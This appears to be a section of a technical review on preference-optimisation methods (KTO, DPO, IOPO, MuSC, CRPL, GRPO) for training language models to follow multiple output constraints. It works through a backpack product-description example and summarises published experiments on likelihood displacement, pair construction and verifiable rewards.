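KTO trains on single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable. This suits constraint checking because a verifier's pass-or-fail result can serve as the label. In the example, answer A is desirable, and B and C are undesirable. KTO doesn't need pairs, so it can still use an instruction with only failed answers.

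Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base the method on the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. With the same log-ratio ℓ, the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

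The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of answer counts. The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so a desirable answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds this divergence. Computing z₀ exactly would require new samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each instruction in a small batch with the answer to the next instruction, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. They treat the result as a constant during the update, so it affects only how strongly each example counts. Developers can set z₀ to 0 if the model has already had SFT on the same desirable answers. Removing it in other cases can hurt performance. In one test, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 53.5% to 49.5%.

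KTO's weights on desirable and undesirable examples, λ_D and λ_U, are useful for difficult constraints, where most sampled answers fail. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. If one answer passes for every ten that fail, λ_D should be between 10 and 15 when λ_U is 1.

Wrong labels also affect KTO differently. The gradient from an example shrinks as its log-ratio moves far from z₀ in either direction, so an example whose label conflicts with the rest of the data eventually has little influence. This limits the effect of some of a judge's mistakes, but it can also prevent the model from learning from correct examples of a difficult constraint.

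When preference labels contradict each other, DPO keeps the trained model closer to the reference policy. If a judge prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons and β is 0.1, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A to B by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference policy wrote B 100 times as often as A, the trained model would still write B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a KTO update with equal weights raises A relative to B in such a case. This helps only if the judge's majority preference is correct. It also matters less when the labels are more consistent, because at 90% agreement DPO's factor is about 3.5 billion.

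### One change under both losses

Suppose training lowers the good answer's log-probability by 5 and the bad answer's by 20. The good answer becomes about 150 times less likely than before, and the bad one nearly 500 million times less likely. The table shows the losses for β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and weights of 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| KTO, desirable term | 0.500 | 0.622 |
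| KTO, undesirable term | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| KTO, both terms | 1.000 | 0.742 |

For DPO, the implied rewards are −0.5 and −2.0. The gap is 1.5, so the loss is −log σ(1.5) = 0.201. The loss depends only on this gap, so it doesn't show that the good answer fell. It would also be 0.201 if the good answer had risen by 5 and the bad one had fallen by 10.

KTO's total loss also drops, so KTO doesn't rule out a fall in the good answer's log-probability either. But its loss differs between the two cases, at 0.742 for the first and 0.646 for the second. After the falls of 5 and 20, KTO also pushes the good answer up 2.2 times as strongly as it pushes the bad one down, whereas DPO's two pushes remain equal. This correction fades if the good answer falls too far. After a fall of 60, the upward push would be only 1% as strong as at the start.

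Ethayarajh and colleagues saw both implied rewards fall in practice when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too high.

### One signal for a whole answer

Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, criticise both DPO and KTO for treating all tokens equally, since each label covers a whole answer.

In DPO, a pair of near-identical answers can partly solve this problem. Answers A and B both start with "This", so the upward and downward pushes on that word's probability cancel exactly. At the next word, DPO raises the probability of "recycled" and lowers that of "waterproof", as the shop needs. The remaining words match but follow different text. DPO makes "28 litres" more likely after a correct opening and less likely after "waterproof", so these pushes only roughly cancel. The signal from answers A and C is less clear because they differ in word order as well as in the comma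 and the warranty.

KTO has no such cancellation within an example. If answer B appears alone, labeled undesirable, training lowers the probability of every word in it, including "two-year warranty". The model can learn that "waterproof" was the problem only if other examples include the warranty in desirable answers.

PPO's value model can in principle locate the mistake, as in the earlier calculation, but it too has to learn from whole-answer rewards. If it hasn't learned that "waterproof" lowers the score, PPO spreads the penalty across the whole answer.

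Wang and colleagues propose labels for each step instead. In an incorrect maths solution, tokens in correct steps get the label 1 and tokens in incorrect steps get 0. A second output of the model learns to predict these labels as the text develops. Their method improved results on two maths benchmarks by 3% to 10%, with and without step labels. For output constraints, a program could label the offending comma and a judge could label "waterproof". But an omission, such as the missing warranty, has no token of its own, so its label could only go at the end of the answer.

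### Why good answers become less likely

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall while the loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found it on test data, so it is not limited to the training examples.

The shop doesn't need answer A word for word, so the fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good descriptions with the same five facts. It is harmful if the probability moves to descriptions that break other constraints. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO has often reduced performance in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct. Instructions with many constraints may pose a similar problem, because few texts satisfy all of them.

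Razin and colleagues produced harmful displacement using one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation is that similar words have similar internal representations, so training can't easily change one word's score without changing the other's. In a simplified version, words sit on a single axis, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. A word's score is its position multiplied by the model's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training shifts the state by the difference between their positions, 1 − 2 = −1. The scores then change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

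Training on constraint feedback could have the same effect. If the model represents answers A and B as differing mainly in how many claims they make about the bag, training on this pair may teach it to make fewer claims. It would stop writing "waterproof" but also start leaving out the warranty.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

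S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the good and the bad answer, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two sums entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means greater similarity and predicts a larger fall in the good answer's probability. In experiments on groups of 512 pairs, ranking the groups by this score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by this fall, called displacement, and good answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely.

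Answer B is answer A plus one word, so S⁻ is roughly S⁺ plus another vector, and the score is roughly the product of S⁺ with that vector. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of such products between answers were positive, which suggests that this pair would score high. But overlap in wording isn't a reliable sign of displacement, since edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict it in the same experiments.

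Ren and Sutherland identified a different cause, the squeezing effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises. Lowering a bad answer's probability moves most of the freed probability to whatever was already most likely. Suppose that after "This" the model gives "durable" a probability of 0.6, "recycled" 0.3 and "waterproof" 0.1. A training step that only lowers "waterproof" raises the scores of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so "durable", another unsupported claim, gets twice the boost of "recycled". With answers A and B, DPO offsets this by also raising "recycled" at that point, but KTO does not if it trains on answer B alone. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both squeezing and good answers losing probability during DPO training of Pythia-410M, a small open model.

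DPO's loss itself also gives a reason for both answers in a pair to become less likely. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the loss also follows from a second objective, which penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. For an answer whose probability is t times its reference value, the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If the penalty covered all possible answers, they couldn't all fall to 37%, because their probabilities must add up to 1, but two answers can both fall that far when it covers only them. Under this second objective, the best policy gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Constraint checks usually meet this condition, because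 many texts outside the dataset would also get full marks.

The proof shows that DPO's loss permits displacement, not that it always happens. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reports an argument that displacement is inevitable, but the low-scoring pairs of Razin and colleagues are a counterexample. The argument is that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's own answers, equals a negative KL divergence, so it must fall as soon as the policy changes. However, the good answers in a dataset are selected, so their log-ratio need not follow that average.

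### Keeping good answers likely

One remedy for the falling probability of good answers is to add an SFT term to the loss, −α log π_θ(y⁺|x), where α is its weight. In the worked example, DPO's loss dropped by 0.492 while the good answer's log-probability fell by 5. With α = 0.1, that fall adds 0.5 to the loss, so the same change now raises the total loss slightly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in good answers' probability, although it includes no comparison without the term.

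Razin and colleagues compared adding an SFT term with filtering the data when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model had written the answers in the preference pairs itself, and in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO caused displacement that lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further.

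For constraint training, this suggests that the good and bad answers should differ in whether they comply with the constraint. If both comply and the label reflects only style, the pair resembles the two refusals. This also somewhat weakens the case for using near-identical answers, which make it clear which word was wrong but may be hard for the model to separate internally.

Pipano and colleagues change the drift penalty instead. Their SquaredPO divides β by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability, so β doubles when the probability halves. A much smaller shift is therefore enough to reach the same loss. If the good answer's probability stays the same, the bad answer's log-probability must fall by 15 for DPO to reach a loss of 0.201, but only by about 2 for SquaredPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement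 and performed about as well as DPO on standard tests.

Making the good answers more probable doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

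### Fixed data and fresh samples

PPO is an online method, meaning it learns from answers the current policy has just generated. DPO and KTO usually train offline, on a fixed dataset.

Suppose training teaches the model to avoid "waterproof", and it starts to write "water-resistant" instead. A fixed dataset may contain no example of this new mistake, so the loss can keep improving while the model makes it. PPO samples the new descriptions, so the verifier can give them a low score, but a verifier that accepts "water-resistant" will reward it. If the model almost never meets a constraint, PPO also has hardly any successes to reinforce, while a fixed dataset can include correct answers from a stronger model.

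In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and PPO on two kinds of data in a simulation with 100 possible answers. When the training pairs covered all answers evenly, DPO's updates were strongest on answers far from both the model's usual answers and the preferred ones, while PPO's updates stayed closer to what the model already wrote. When the pairs came from the current model, the two methods behaved similarly, which suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from its data.

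Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to an imbalance in DPO. If the bad answer is ten times less likely than the good one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the bad answer's probability as to the same change in the good answer's. However, the loss is equally sensitive to changes in the two log-probabilities, so the imbalance depends on the unit of measurement. The simulation also contains no language model and assumes that training on one answer barely affects the scores of others. Razin and colleagues argue that such effects between similar answers are the main cause of displacement.

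The refusal experiment shows why this assumption matters. DPO made the model less safe even though the preference pairs came from the model's own answers. The researchers sampled those answers once, before training, so the data no longer matched the policy as it changed. The experiment shows that a single round of self-written pairs isn't enough to fix the problem, but the researchers didn't test pairs renewed during training.

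Iterative DPO collects new training pairs in each round. The current policy writes several answers, verifiers choose a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle repeats. KTO can also be run in rounds, and it can use every answer without forming pairs. In each new round, the verifiers can catch mistakes that the previous round introduced. But as the model improves, more of its answers comply, so pairs that differ in compliance become harder to find. Liang and colleagues' results on IFEval show that training on pairs of a model's own answers can improve constraint following, but they don't show how much of the gain depended on the answers being the model's own.

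PPO's clipped objective can also run on fixed data. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran it this way, with rewards of +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones. It matched DPO in ratings of general quality for every model except the largest, Llama-30B. Ordinary PPO and offline DPO differ in both the loss and the data, so comparing them can't show on its own which one caused a difference in results.

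## Building preference pairs for instructions with many constraints

DPO trains the model only on the differences between the two answers in each pair, so the choice of pairs determines what the model can learn. Suppose the shop pairs answer A with a bad description that has 90 words, three commas, an invented rain cover and a chatty tone. The label is correct, but the model can lower its loss by writing shorter or drier text without learning about commas. More data helps only if these features vary separately. If the bad answers are nearly always longer, the model can still lower its loss by writing shorter text.

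### Correcting a bad answer

One way to remove irrelevant differences is to make the good answer by editing the bad one. He, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Complex to Simple*, had LLaMA2-13B-Chat answer 1,467 instructions, most with three to five constraints of the types in IFEval. Programs found the constraints that each answer broke, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed them one at a time. An answer that broke three constraints therefore went through four versions, and He and colleagues paired the last with each of the earlier three.

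Correction gave better answers than asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to write them from scratch. Only 6% of the original answers met every constraint, compared with 22% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers and 35% of the corrected ones. Almost two thirds of the "good" answers therefore still broke at least one constraint.

He and colleagues worried that DPO alone could leave both answers in a pair with a low probability, the displacement problem described earlier, so they added the SFT loss on the final answer to the DPO loss, with equal weight. On IFEval, LLaMA2-13B-Chat met every constraint in 29.9% of answers before training, 46.2% after SFT on the corrected answers and 48.2% with the combined loss. For Mistral-7B, the combined loss was only 0.2 points better than SFT alone. The main results include no model trained with DPO alone, so they don't show how much adding the SFT loss helped.

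The training data used IFEval's constraint types, which makes these gains easier to achieve. On FollowBench, where almost all the constraints were new to the model, both trained versions of LLaMA2-13B-Chat scored within a point of the original.

### How different should the answers be?

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of a preference pair matter. They generated 48,000 instructions, each with four, five or six constraints drawn from 23 that programs can check. These include alliteration, a maximum word length and a fixed number of brackets, and none overlap with IFEval's constraints. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different selections of pairs, then tested it on IFEval and on harder instructions that combine four to six of IFEval's constraints.

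Training on the rejected answers as well as the good ones improved constraint following in one comparison. SFT on the good answers alone raised the all-constraints rate on IFEval from 71.7% to 74.8%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 78.7%. On the six-constraint test, SFT left the rate at about 7% and DPO raised it to 13.6%.

Kim and colleagues built preference pairs in two ways to test whether the paired answers should share an opening. First, they sampled 64 independent answers per instruction and paired high scorers with low scorers. Second, they used a tree search, in which the model writes part of an answer, tries several continuations and completes each one. Two completions from the same point share an opening, which cancels out of the DPO loss.

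Across 16 training setups, shared openings raised the average all-constraints rate by 0.5 points on IFEval and 1.7 points on the four-constraint test, though they lowered the IFEval rate in five setups. They helped most when the answers were close in quality. When the good answer met four constraints and the bad one three, the IFEval rate was 79.6% with shared openings and 76.7% with independent answers. The search also changes which answers enter the data, so the shared openings may not explain the whole gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't justify the extra complexity in ordinary settings.

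The gap between the answers, meaning how many more constraints the good one meets, mattered more. The table shows how often models met every constraint in an IFEval prompt after training on pairs of independent answers to four-constraint instructions. Each run used the same number of pairs.

| Gap | Good answer meets 3 of 4 | Good answer meets 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 constraints | 79.0% | 79.2% |
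| 2 constraints | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| 1 constraint | 74.6% | 74.1% |

DPO's loss does not depend on the size of the gap, so the likely explanation is that when the gap is wider, more of the differences between two independent answers concern constraints.

The two columns are nearly the same, so a good answer doesn't have to meet every constraint. This is useful for hard instructions, where a strict SFT filter would discard an answer that meets three of four constraints. But a pair can reinforce a violation if the good answer breaks a constraint that the bad answer respects, such as a ban on commas. If violations fall at random, this happens in half of the pairs where the good answer breaks one of four constraints and the bad answer breaks two. The problem didn't visibly hurt the scores here, perhaps because both answers tended to break the same difficult constraints.

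The advantage of wide gaps also depends on how many pairs are available. With tree search and equal numbers of pairs, training on a gap of one gave 75.7% and a gap of three gave 79.5%. In a separate set of runs, a gap of one gave 79.6%. Those runs probably used more pairs, because tree search finds many pairs with narrow gaps and Kim and colleagues did not have to discard any to match the smaller number with wide gaps. Mixing narrow and wide gaps sometimes beat using wide gaps alone, but not reliably.

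Training on instructions with more constraints did not produce a better model. With independent answers and a gap of two, training on four, five and six constraints gave rates of 14.8%, 13.6% and 12.9% on the six-constraint test. However, a gap of two is half of the constraints in a four-constraint instruction and only a third in a six-constraint one, so the sets with more constraints also had less relative contrast.

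### Dropping constraints to make the bad answer

Sampling 64 answers takes a lot of compute, and many of them may break the same constraints. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates the contrast between better and worse answers. It splits an instruction into its constraints, deletes some at random and has the model answer both the full and the shortened version. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer to the full instruction over the answer to the shortened one, with the full instruction as the prompt for both.

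If the shortened backpack instruction lacks the ban on further facts, the model may well write "waterproof", which gives a pair like A and B. This method needs no stronger model or judge, but it doesn't check the answers. If the shortened instruction lacks the word limit, the model may still write 21 words, and DPO would train the model against an answer that complies.

MuSC also gives each token its own weight in the DPO loss. The weight depends on the entropy H of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and rises as it becomes less sure. For the full instruction x and the shortened one x′, the weight at position t is

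$$w_t=\begin{cases}\min\left(2,\;H_t(x)/H_t(x')\right) & \text{in the good answer}\\[4pt] \min\left(2,\;H_t(x')/H_t(x)\right) & \text{in the bad answer}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that the full instruction makes "recycled" fairly certain to follow "This", with an entropy of 0.4. Without the ban on further facts, many adjectives are plausible and the entropy is 1.2. The ratio 1.2 / 0.4 is 3, so "waterproof" in answer B gets the maximum weight of 2. "Recycled" in answer A gets 0.33, so training pushes "waterproof" down six times as hard as it pushes "recycled" up. Because of the squeezing effect, this is harmless here, since "recycled" is the most likely word, but it could matter when the most likely word is also wrong.

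Huang and colleagues trained two models on answers to 2,000 existing instructions, and separately on instructions that the models had generated themselves. In Self-Reward, the main alternative, the model scores its own answers to choose the pairs. The table shows how often answers met all the constraints.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, CFBench | Llama-3-8B, FollowBench | Qwen2-7B, CFBench | Qwen2-7B, FollowBench |
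|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 62.4% | 36% | 59.8% |
| SFT, existing instructions | 20% | 50.1% | 35% | 47.4% |
| Self-Reward, existing instructions | 27% | 60.9% | 37% | 56.5% |
| MuSC, existing instructions | 30% | 66.9% | 44% | 62.7% |
| MuSC, self-generated instructions | 32% | 66.7% | 42% | 62.6% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the pairs rather than the token weights. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to two variants of DPO, removing the weights lowered Llama's CFBench rate by 0 to 4 points, and the unweighted versions still scored 30% to 33%. The weights may matter more for knowledge, mathematics and programming, where the average test score rose slightly after training with them and fell slightly after training without them.

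Small differences in CFBench scores should be treated with caution. Huang and colleagues report 30% for MuSC in their main results and 34% in a comparison of weighting methods. Both scores appear to come from the same Llama model, because its score and average answer length on another benchmark are identical in both places. That gap is as large as most of the differences between the weighting methods.

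### Changing the instruction instead of the answer

Every pair so far has two answers to one instruction. An altered-instruction pair instead has one answer and two instructions, one that the answer satisfies and one that it violates. Let x₁ be the original backpack instruction, and let x₂ be the same except that it requires at least one comma. Answer A has no commas, so it satisfies x₁ and violates x₂.

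The same two answers appear under both instructions, so neither length nor style can explain the label. Making answer A more likely by the same factor under both instructions wouldn't help either, because the two changes cancel. The model has to connect the answer with the constraint. By contrast, if the preferred answer in an ordinary pair has no commas, a model can satisfy that pair by avoiding commas everywhere, even when a customer asks for them.

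The difficulty is that the term β log Z(x) in DPO's derivation cancels only when both answers respond to the same instruction. With one answer y and two instructions, the difference in reward, written with the log-ratio ℓ, is

$$r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)=\beta\big[\ell(x_1,y)-\ell(x_2,y)\big]+\beta\big[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big]$$

The second bracket remains. Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, so it is larger for instructions that the reference policy already follows well. A loss that omits the bracket therefore mixes the difficulty of the instructions with the quality of the answer.

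Suppose the reward is 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, β is 0.1, and the reference policy complies with x₁ half the time but with x₂ only 5% of the time. Z is then about 11,000 for x₁ and 1,100 for x₂, so the second bracket contributes 0.23. Answer A's true reward gap is 1, so the best policy's log-ratios account for the remaining 0.77. If the compliance rates were swapped, the log-ratios would account for 1.23. A loss without the Z terms would therefore make the log-ratio gap too large in the first case and too small in the second.

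### How IOPO removes the Z terms

Input-output preference optimisation (*IOPO*; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding a second answer. In the example, this could be answer D: "Made of recycled nylon, this backpack holds 28 litres and weighs 900 grams. It has a padded laptop sleeve and a two-year warranty." D has one comma, so it satisfies x₂ and violates x₁.

Call answer A y₁ and answer D y₂. The two instructions and two answers form four combinations. IOPO puts the matched ones, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), in one group and the mismatched ones, (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), in another. It adds up the rewards in each group and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the totals. After substituting the policy for the reward, the totals are

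$$\begin{aligned}R_{\text{matched}}&=\beta\big[\ell(x_1,y_1)+\ell(x_2,y_2)\big]+\beta\log Z(x_1)+\beta\log Z(x_2)\\ R_{\text{mismatched}}&=\beta\big[\ell(x_1,y_2)+\ell(x_2,y_1)\big]+\beta\log Z(x_1)+\beta\log Z(x_2)\end{aligned}$$

Each instruction appears once in each group, so both totals contain the same Z terms, and subtracting one from the other removes them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell(x_1,y_1)+\ell(x_2,y_2)-\ell(x_1,y_2)-\ell(x_2,y_1)\big]\Big)$$

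Only a better match between instructions and answers reduces this loss. Raising the score of answer A equally under both instructions has no effect, because A appears once with each sign. Differences between the instructions alone, such as length, cancel in the same way.

The terms can also be grouped by instruction:

$$\big[\ell(x_1,y_1)-\ell(x_1,y_2)\big]+\big[\ell(x_2,y_2)-\ell(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

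These are the margins of two ordinary DPO pairs, A over D under x₁ and D over A under x₂. DPO on both pairs therefore uses the same four combinations as IOPO. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. The directions differ later because DPO requires each margin to be positive, while in IOPO a large margin under one instruction can make up for a poor one under the other. A fair test of IOPO therefore has to compare it with DPO on both pairs.

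### TRACE and the test of IOPO

Zhang and colleagues also built TRACE, a dataset of 119,345 training and 1,042 test instructions. Qwen2-72B-Instruct expanded simple requests by adding up to 15 constraints to each, and the training instructions have 4.4 on average. The constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples, so many are soft. The same model wrote and scored the training answers, and only those with full marks stayed in the data. People checked the test instructions but not the training set.

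For IOPO, Qwen2-72B-Instruct added, removed or revised constraints to create an instruction that the existing answer would violate, then wrote a new answer for it. Removing constraints can't create such an instruction on its own, because an answer that meets every constraint also meets any subset of them. If constraints are only added, the new answer meets the longer list and so also satisfies the original instruction. Of the three operations, only revision can make each answer violate the other instruction, as in the comma example. A final check by the same model may have caught some of the faulty groups.

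The table gives all-constraints rates. GPT-4o judged the responses for TRACE and CFBench, and the IFEval results use strict scoring. The TRACE columns cover only instructions with more than one constraint.

| Training | Qwen2-7B: TRACE | IFEval | CFBench | Llama-3.1-8B: TRACE | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 51.6% | 39.1% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| SFT | 56.1% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 62.9% | 71.0% | 43.2% |
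| DPO, separate data | 67.2% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 48.1% |
| DPO, both IOPO pairs | 67.1% | 56.7% | 46.8% | 69.0% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| Altered-instruction pairs only | 66.7% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 69.6% | 77.3% | 48.6% |
| IOPO | 68.9% | 59.9% | 47.0% | 70.7% | 78.2% | 49.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report that on TRACE, IOPO beat SFT by an average of 8.15 points and DPO by 2.18. On the other benchmarks, they report average gains of 5.91 points over SFT and 2.83 over DPO. These averages include measures that the table leaves out. Most of the 2.83-point gain over DPO comes from IFEval, which they count twice, with strict and loose scoring. On CFBench and ComplexBench, both of which use a judge model, the average gain over DPO was 1.3 points.

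The main DPO baseline was trained on different data from IOPO. Its bad answers came from prompting Qwen2-72B-Instruct for a worse response to the original instruction, and its training data left out the altered instructions and their answers. Zhang and colleagues' ablation without "input preference" is the fairer comparison, since its formula is DPO on both of IOPO's answer pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the change in data raises the IFEval rate from 71.5% to 77.9%, and IOPO's loss adds only 0.3 points. With Qwen2-7B, the data adds 4.0 points and the loss adds 3.2. Averaged over all eight measures, the loss adds about 1.5 points for each model, a little over half of IOPO's total lead over DPO. IOPO also outperformed SFT and DPO in a separate test with equal numbers of training tokens.

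The altered-instruction row tests how much the Z problem matters. This version compares one answer under two instructions and leaves out the Z terms, yet it performs about as well as DPO on the same data. The errors from omitting those terms may partly offset each other, because each instruction appears in one comparison as the one the answer satisfies and in another as the one it violates. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of IOPO that takes less compute because it drops half of the expression. Its Z terms no longer cancel, but it lost only about half a point on average. In these experiments, exact cancellation seems to matter less than having instructions that differ in one constraint.

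IOPO also took longer to train, at 34 hours compared with 26 for DPO and 15 for SFT. It used about twice as much memory as DPO and four times as much as SFT.

### Choosing how to alter a constraint

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (CRPL) distinguishes three ways an altered constraint can relate to the original. If the original sets a maximum of 50 words, a maximum of 80 accepts every answer that was valid before, a range of 30 to 80 accepts only some of them, and a minimum of 60 accepts none.

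CRPL trains on all three kinds. For the partial overlap, it collects answers of about 20, 40 and 70 words. Under the original limit, the 20-word and 40-word answers beat the 70-word one. Under the range, the 40-word and 70-word answers beat the 20-word one. A model trained on these pairs can't rely on "shorter is better", and the pairs include one text, the 40-word answer, that satisfies both instructions. Because each pair compares two answers to the same instruction, the Z terms cancel and ordinary DPO is enough.

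The paper says that IOPO and MuSC cover only the case with no common answers. That description doesn't fit MuSC well, since deleting a constraint always leaves the original answers valid.

The table below shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met all constraints after DPO on 12,000 pairs from each source. The IFEval column uses 108 instructions that CRPL kept out of training.

| Source of pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
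|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Sampling and verifying answers | 75.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% |
| Teacher correction (He and colleagues) | 74.1% | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 52.5% |
| CRPL, from IFEval instructions | 90.7% | 32.0% | 55.4% |
| CRPL, from IFBench training instructions | 82.2% | 34.9% | 57.5% |

The 90.7% partly reflects practice on the same constraint types, so the 82.2% is better evidence that the method carries over to IFEval. CRPL also improved FollowBench scores, although its training covered only hard constraints. The comparison with teacher correction is uneven because its pairs came from LLaMA2-13B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3.1 wrote CRPL's answers. DeepSeek V3.1 also wrote the good answers for the sampling baseline, so a stronger model alone doesn't explain CRPL's lead over that method. The baselines don't include IOPO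 or MuSC.

Leaving out any one kind of alteration lowered the IFEval rate from 90.7% to between 82.9% and 85.9%. The largest drop came from removing the alterations with no common answers, which give the clearest contrast. But the largest and smallest drops differ by three points, or about three answers on 108 instructions, so the results are stronger evidence for using a mixture than for ranking the kinds of alteration in it.

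## Reinforcement learning against automatic constraint checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's results directly as a reward, whereas DPO uses them only to choose and label pairs of answers. RLVR can use PPO, but most recent studies of output constraints use GRPO, which takes less compute because it needs no value model.

### From verifier results to an update

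Each round of GRPO has five steps.

1. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same instruction, between 4 and 32 of them in the studies below.
2. A verifier checks each constraint in each answer.
3. A formula combines the results into one reward rᵢ for answer i, usually the share of constraints met.
4. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
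5. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with PPO's clipping and a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The group mean does the job of PPO's value model, since it estimates how well the policy usually does on this instruction. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't single out the word "waterproof" within one answer.

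Suppose the policy writes answers A, B and C from the backpack example and a fourth description that also adds one invented feature. The reward can be fractional (the share of constraints met) or all-or-nothing (1 if the answer meets every constraint, 0 otherwise).

| Answer | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
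| C | 0.5 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fourth answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the fractional reward, answer B scores exactly the group average, so this round does not discourage "waterproof". The all-or-nothing reward penalizes B, but as much as it penalizes C, which breaks twice as many constraints.

If answer A were missing from the group, every all-or-nothing reward would be 0, and so would the mean and every advantage. The policy would then learn nothing from the group. The same happens when every answer passes. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For p = 5%, that chance is 66% with eight answers and 19% with 32.

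A fractional reward makes ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If all four descriptions meet every constraint except the ban on adding facts, they all score 0.75 and the model learns nothing about inventing features.

Developers can also choose instructions that are likely to produce mixed results. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe training a large open model at Amazon. They removed instructions that their policy passed more than 80% of the time in eight attempts, and those that a teacher model failed four times in a row.

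### Partial credit compared with all-or-nothing

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues compared the two rewards under GRPO in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MulDimIF and on a dataset released with *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The fractional reward led to slightly higher all-constraints rates (89.1% against 88.3% on MulDimIF and 57.1% against 56.4% on the other dataset), but these gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs.

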